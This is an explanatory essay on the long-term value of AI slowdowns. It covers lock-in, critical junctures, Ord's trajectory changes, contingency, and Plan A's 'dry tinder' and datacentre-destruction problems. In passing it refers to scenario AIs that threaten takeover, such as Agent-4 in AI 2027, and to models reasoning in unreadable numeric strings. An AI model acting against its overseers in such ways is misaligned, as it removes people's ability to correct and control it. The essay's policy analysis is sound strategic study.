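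A government would not need all of this at the beginning. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which rulers who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per term, the rulers have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten terms, or about 10,000 years, but they will lose power eventually. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves with every term, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

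The Oversight Committee in AI 2027's slowdown ending could start such a process. The most lasting effect of its vote against Agent-4 might then be to leave the committee's members in charge of the AIs, even though the vote was not about who should be in charge.

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how much better or worse it might turn out, will fall by about a third this century, so about two-thirds would remain. He expects most of the reduction to come from events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

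### Critical junctures

In Pólya's urn, each draw matters less than the one before, but institutions can become easier to change again after a long period of stability, for instance during a war or crisis. Capoccia and Kelemen call these periods, when the usual constraints loosen, critical junctures. They also give more weight to deliberate choices by powerful people than Arthur does, since his model treats the order in which users arrive as random.

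A critical juncture has to be short compared with how long its effects last. Capoccia and Kelemen call the ratio of the two durations temporal leverage. In AI 2027, humans have about four months to change course. If their choice shaped the next forty years, the ratio would be 120. If the choice only postponed the same ending by eight months, the ratio would be 2.

A period can also be a critical juncture for one institution but not for another. The review that led Nixon to renounce biological weapons was critical for the American programme but hardly affected the Soviet one. A vote to stop training could transform an AI company but have little effect on the takeoff.

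### Moving the future or improving it

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares changes in timing with changes in outcome by drawing a curve of how valuable humanity's situation is at each moment. Readers can choose what counts as value, and a simple version is total happiness minus total suffering. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, so the effect of a decision is the area between the old curve and the new one.

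Take a future that lasts 1,000 years, in which value rises steadily from 1 unit a year now to 9 units a year at the end. The average is 5 units a year and the total is 5,000. Ord's four kinds of change would have roughly these effects:

| Change | Example | Effect if humanity's end date is fixed | Effect if the end date moves too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement: everything happens earlier by the same amount | 1 year earlier | +8 | −1 |
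| Speed-up: everything happens faster from now on | 1% faster | +40 | −50 |
| Gain: every year improves by the same amount | 0.01 units a year | +10 | Does not apply |
| Enhancement: every year improves by the same proportion | 1% better | +50 | Does not apply |

Advancing progress by one year skips a year worth 1 unit. If something like the death of the sun fixes humanity's end date, people get an extra year worth 9 units at the end, for a net gain of 8 units. But the end date may depend on progress. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* describes a hypothetical technology that inevitably causes human extinction soon after its discovery. Advancing progress by a year would then bring extinction forward by a year too, and humanity would lose a year.

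A delay has the opposite effects. A one-year pause in all progress subtracts 8 units if the end date is fixed, but adds 1 unit if it postpones extinction by a year. So a pause that only delays a fatal AI still has some value, because everyone gets another year of life.

These effects are small compared with a change in the chance of survival. Raising the probability that this future happens by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 5,000 = 50 units, about as much as a six-year delay would lose. The difference grows with the length of the future. Ord calculates that for a future of a million years, bringing progress forward by a year is worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by one in a million, and he considers that small improvement in survival much more achievable.

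Ord gives a benefit in the distant future the same weight as one today. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive would see more harm in delay, since a year's pause might mean another year without new medical treatments. That person could still favour a pause, because people now alive would die if an AI killed everyone.

### Would it have happened anyway?

It can be hard to tell whether a decision has made a lasting change or only changed when something happened. Inventing something useful looks like a permanent gain even when somebody else would have invented it later, in which case the inventor has only changed the timing. Ord points out that farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably brought it forward rather than making it possible.

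MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The significance, persistence, contingency framework*, build this question into their formula for the value of an event:

value = significance × persistence × contingency

Significance is how much value the resulting state of affairs adds per year. Persistence is how many years it lasts. Contingency is the share of those years in which it would not have existed without the event. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* illustrates contingency with the novel *Jane Eyre*, which nobody would have written if Charlotte Brontë hadn't. The extinction of the glyptodonts, giant relatives of the armadillo, has lasted about 12,000 years but was probably not very contingent. If one group of hunters had spared the last of them, another group would probably have killed them later.

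Suppose a government creates an AI inspectorate that adds 2 units of value a year for 50 years. If nobody else would ever have created one, all 50 years depend on the decision, so its contingency is 1 and it is worth 2 × 50 × 1 = 100 units. If the next government would have created the same inspectorate ten years later, only ten of the 50 years depend on the decision, so its contingency is 0.2 and it is worth 20 units. The Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA may also have changed only the timing of safety rules, since governments or universities would probably have introduced them eventually.

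Those ten years would matter much more if a dangerous AI arrived during them. A decision that only makes a safeguard arrive sooner can therefore change the outcome, if the safeguard then comes before the danger instead of after it.

### When a pause changes the outcome

A pause in AI development postpones the danger, and it helps if safety work continues in the meantime. Suppose that making superintelligence safe will take somewhere between 0 and 20 years of safety work, with every figure equally likely, and that superintelligence will arrive after five more years of racing. Then

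chance of being ready = (years of safety work done during the pause + years of racing) ÷ 20

Without a pause, the chance is 5 ÷ 20, or 25 per cent. A five-year pause with safety work at full speed raises it to 50 per cent. If safety work runs at half speed during the pause, the chance is about 38 per cent. If it stops, the chance is still 25 per cent, and everything happens five years later.

A pause can also create institutions that outlast it. OpenAI's first pause in 2026 lasted two weeks, but the company kept the stronger isolation and the rule for unexplained alerts that it had introduced.

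One of AI 2040's authors argues in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* that what people do during a slowdown matters more than how long it lasts. The post gives these rough estimates of the chance of a great future:

| Course | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Ten years of Plan A, carried out well | 95% |
| Ten years of simple limits on compute, with no exceptions for safety research | 50% |
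| No slowdown | 20% |

The decision to slow down adds 30 percentage points even if governments handle it crudely, and handling it well adds another 45. These numbers are one person's guesses, and the 95 per cent assumes that governments follow the path in the scenario. On these numbers, a president could make the right choice in 2029 and still lose most of its value through poor decisions afterwards.

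The post gives several reasons for the gap. Simple limits on compute also hold back safety research. Safety research on today's models may also be useless for later ones, just as safety work done before the transformer, the design behind current language models, would mostly have been wasted. Finally, a well-run slowdown lets developers accept a "safety tax" by choosing a safer but less efficient method. For example, they could agree not to build models that reason in strings of numbers that people can't read, and use more compute to get the same ability from models that reason in words.

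A badly run pause could leave the world worse off than no pause. It might use up the political support for a later one, or erase a careful developer's lead. It might also end with far more compute in the world than when it began.

### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson develops this last objection in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge structures out of dry wood to study the fire. Under the plan, software progress nearly stops in about 2030 while countries keep building datacentres. According to Mowshowitz, Curt Tigges has raised a similar worry.

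The AI 2040 team estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast:

speed relative to 2030 = 5^(number of tenfold increases in compute)

In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes the explosion five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 5^2 = 25 times as fast as in 2030. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be 5^4 = 625 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

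More compute is one problem. Another is that more companies and countries would be able to start an intelligence explosion, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another would. Companies would also have published algorithms that the deal barred them from using, and a country that broke the deal could use all of them at once.

A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on the forum LessWrong objected that a year of progress can't shrink to a day, because some experiments take a week however much compute a developer has. If a tenth of the year's work can't go any faster, an explosion that is otherwise 625 times as fast still takes about 37 days, which would be enough time for only a few emergency meetings.

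The effect on safety could be serious even without such extreme speeds. In the earlier example, suppose that after a five-year pause the race took one year instead of five.

| Safety work during the pause | Chance of being ready if the race takes 5 years | Chance of being ready if the race takes 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% |
| Half speed | 38% | 18% |
| Full speed | 50% | 30% |

If the race lasts one year, only the pause with full-speed safety work does better than the 25 per cent chance without a pause. The example assumes that safety work doesn't speed up along with the race. AIs could do much of that work if people could trust them, which would make the faster race less harmful.

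How much this objection matters also depends on how dangerous the race would have been anyway. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion in 2030 were already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making the explosion a hundred times faster could not do much more harm. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 per cent, the extra datacentres could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

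### Would anyone destroy the datacentres?

Kokotajlo accepts that a failed deal could restart the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox introduced, he said that if the deal broke down, datacentres built after it should be destroyed to return each side to roughly where it had started. AI Futures Project's *Plan A* calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

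Under the plan, the United States builds its new datacentres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China builds its own in Canada. The chips work only while they receive encrypted authorisation messages from the other country. Each country also keeps some chips in storage, in proportion to what it had before the deal. If one country broke the deal, the other could cut off the messages and attack the datacentres near its border, though ideally no attack would be needed. The owner could not defend its datacentres there, but it could destroy them as it withdrew so that its rival could not take them.

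Davidson doubts that this would work quickly enough. If inspectors took several days to notice a violation, the explosion might already be over, or the cheating country might have copied its new model elsewhere. The country might also have secretly disabled the shutdown controls or sent troops to protect the buildings.

He worries most that if the United States broke the deal and China found out, nobody would give the order to attack. If China destroyed the American datacentres, it would expect to lose its own. Each country would then have only the compute it kept in storage, and China's would fall from more than half of America's to about a tenth. China might prefer to join the race. To stop the United States from quickly rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. The fear of attacking that makes nuclear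 deterrence work would in this case protect the country that broke the deal.

The threat would therefore be credible only if both governments kept believing that a fast intelligence explosion was worse than economic ruin. Presidents and public opinion change. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years, which is about 7 per cent a year if the risk is constant.

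Davidson suggests that highly reliable AIs could destroy the datacentres automatically if they detected a violation. The governments would then have to make the hardest decision when they signed the deal, and trust AIs to carry it out years later.

He leans instead towards stopping the construction of datacentres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. This plan has drawbacks, since better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and large models that reason in words are probably safer than small ones that don't. But it would be easier to reverse. Governments could allow more compute later if they needed it, but once datacentres were built, governments would have to persuade the owners to destroy them.
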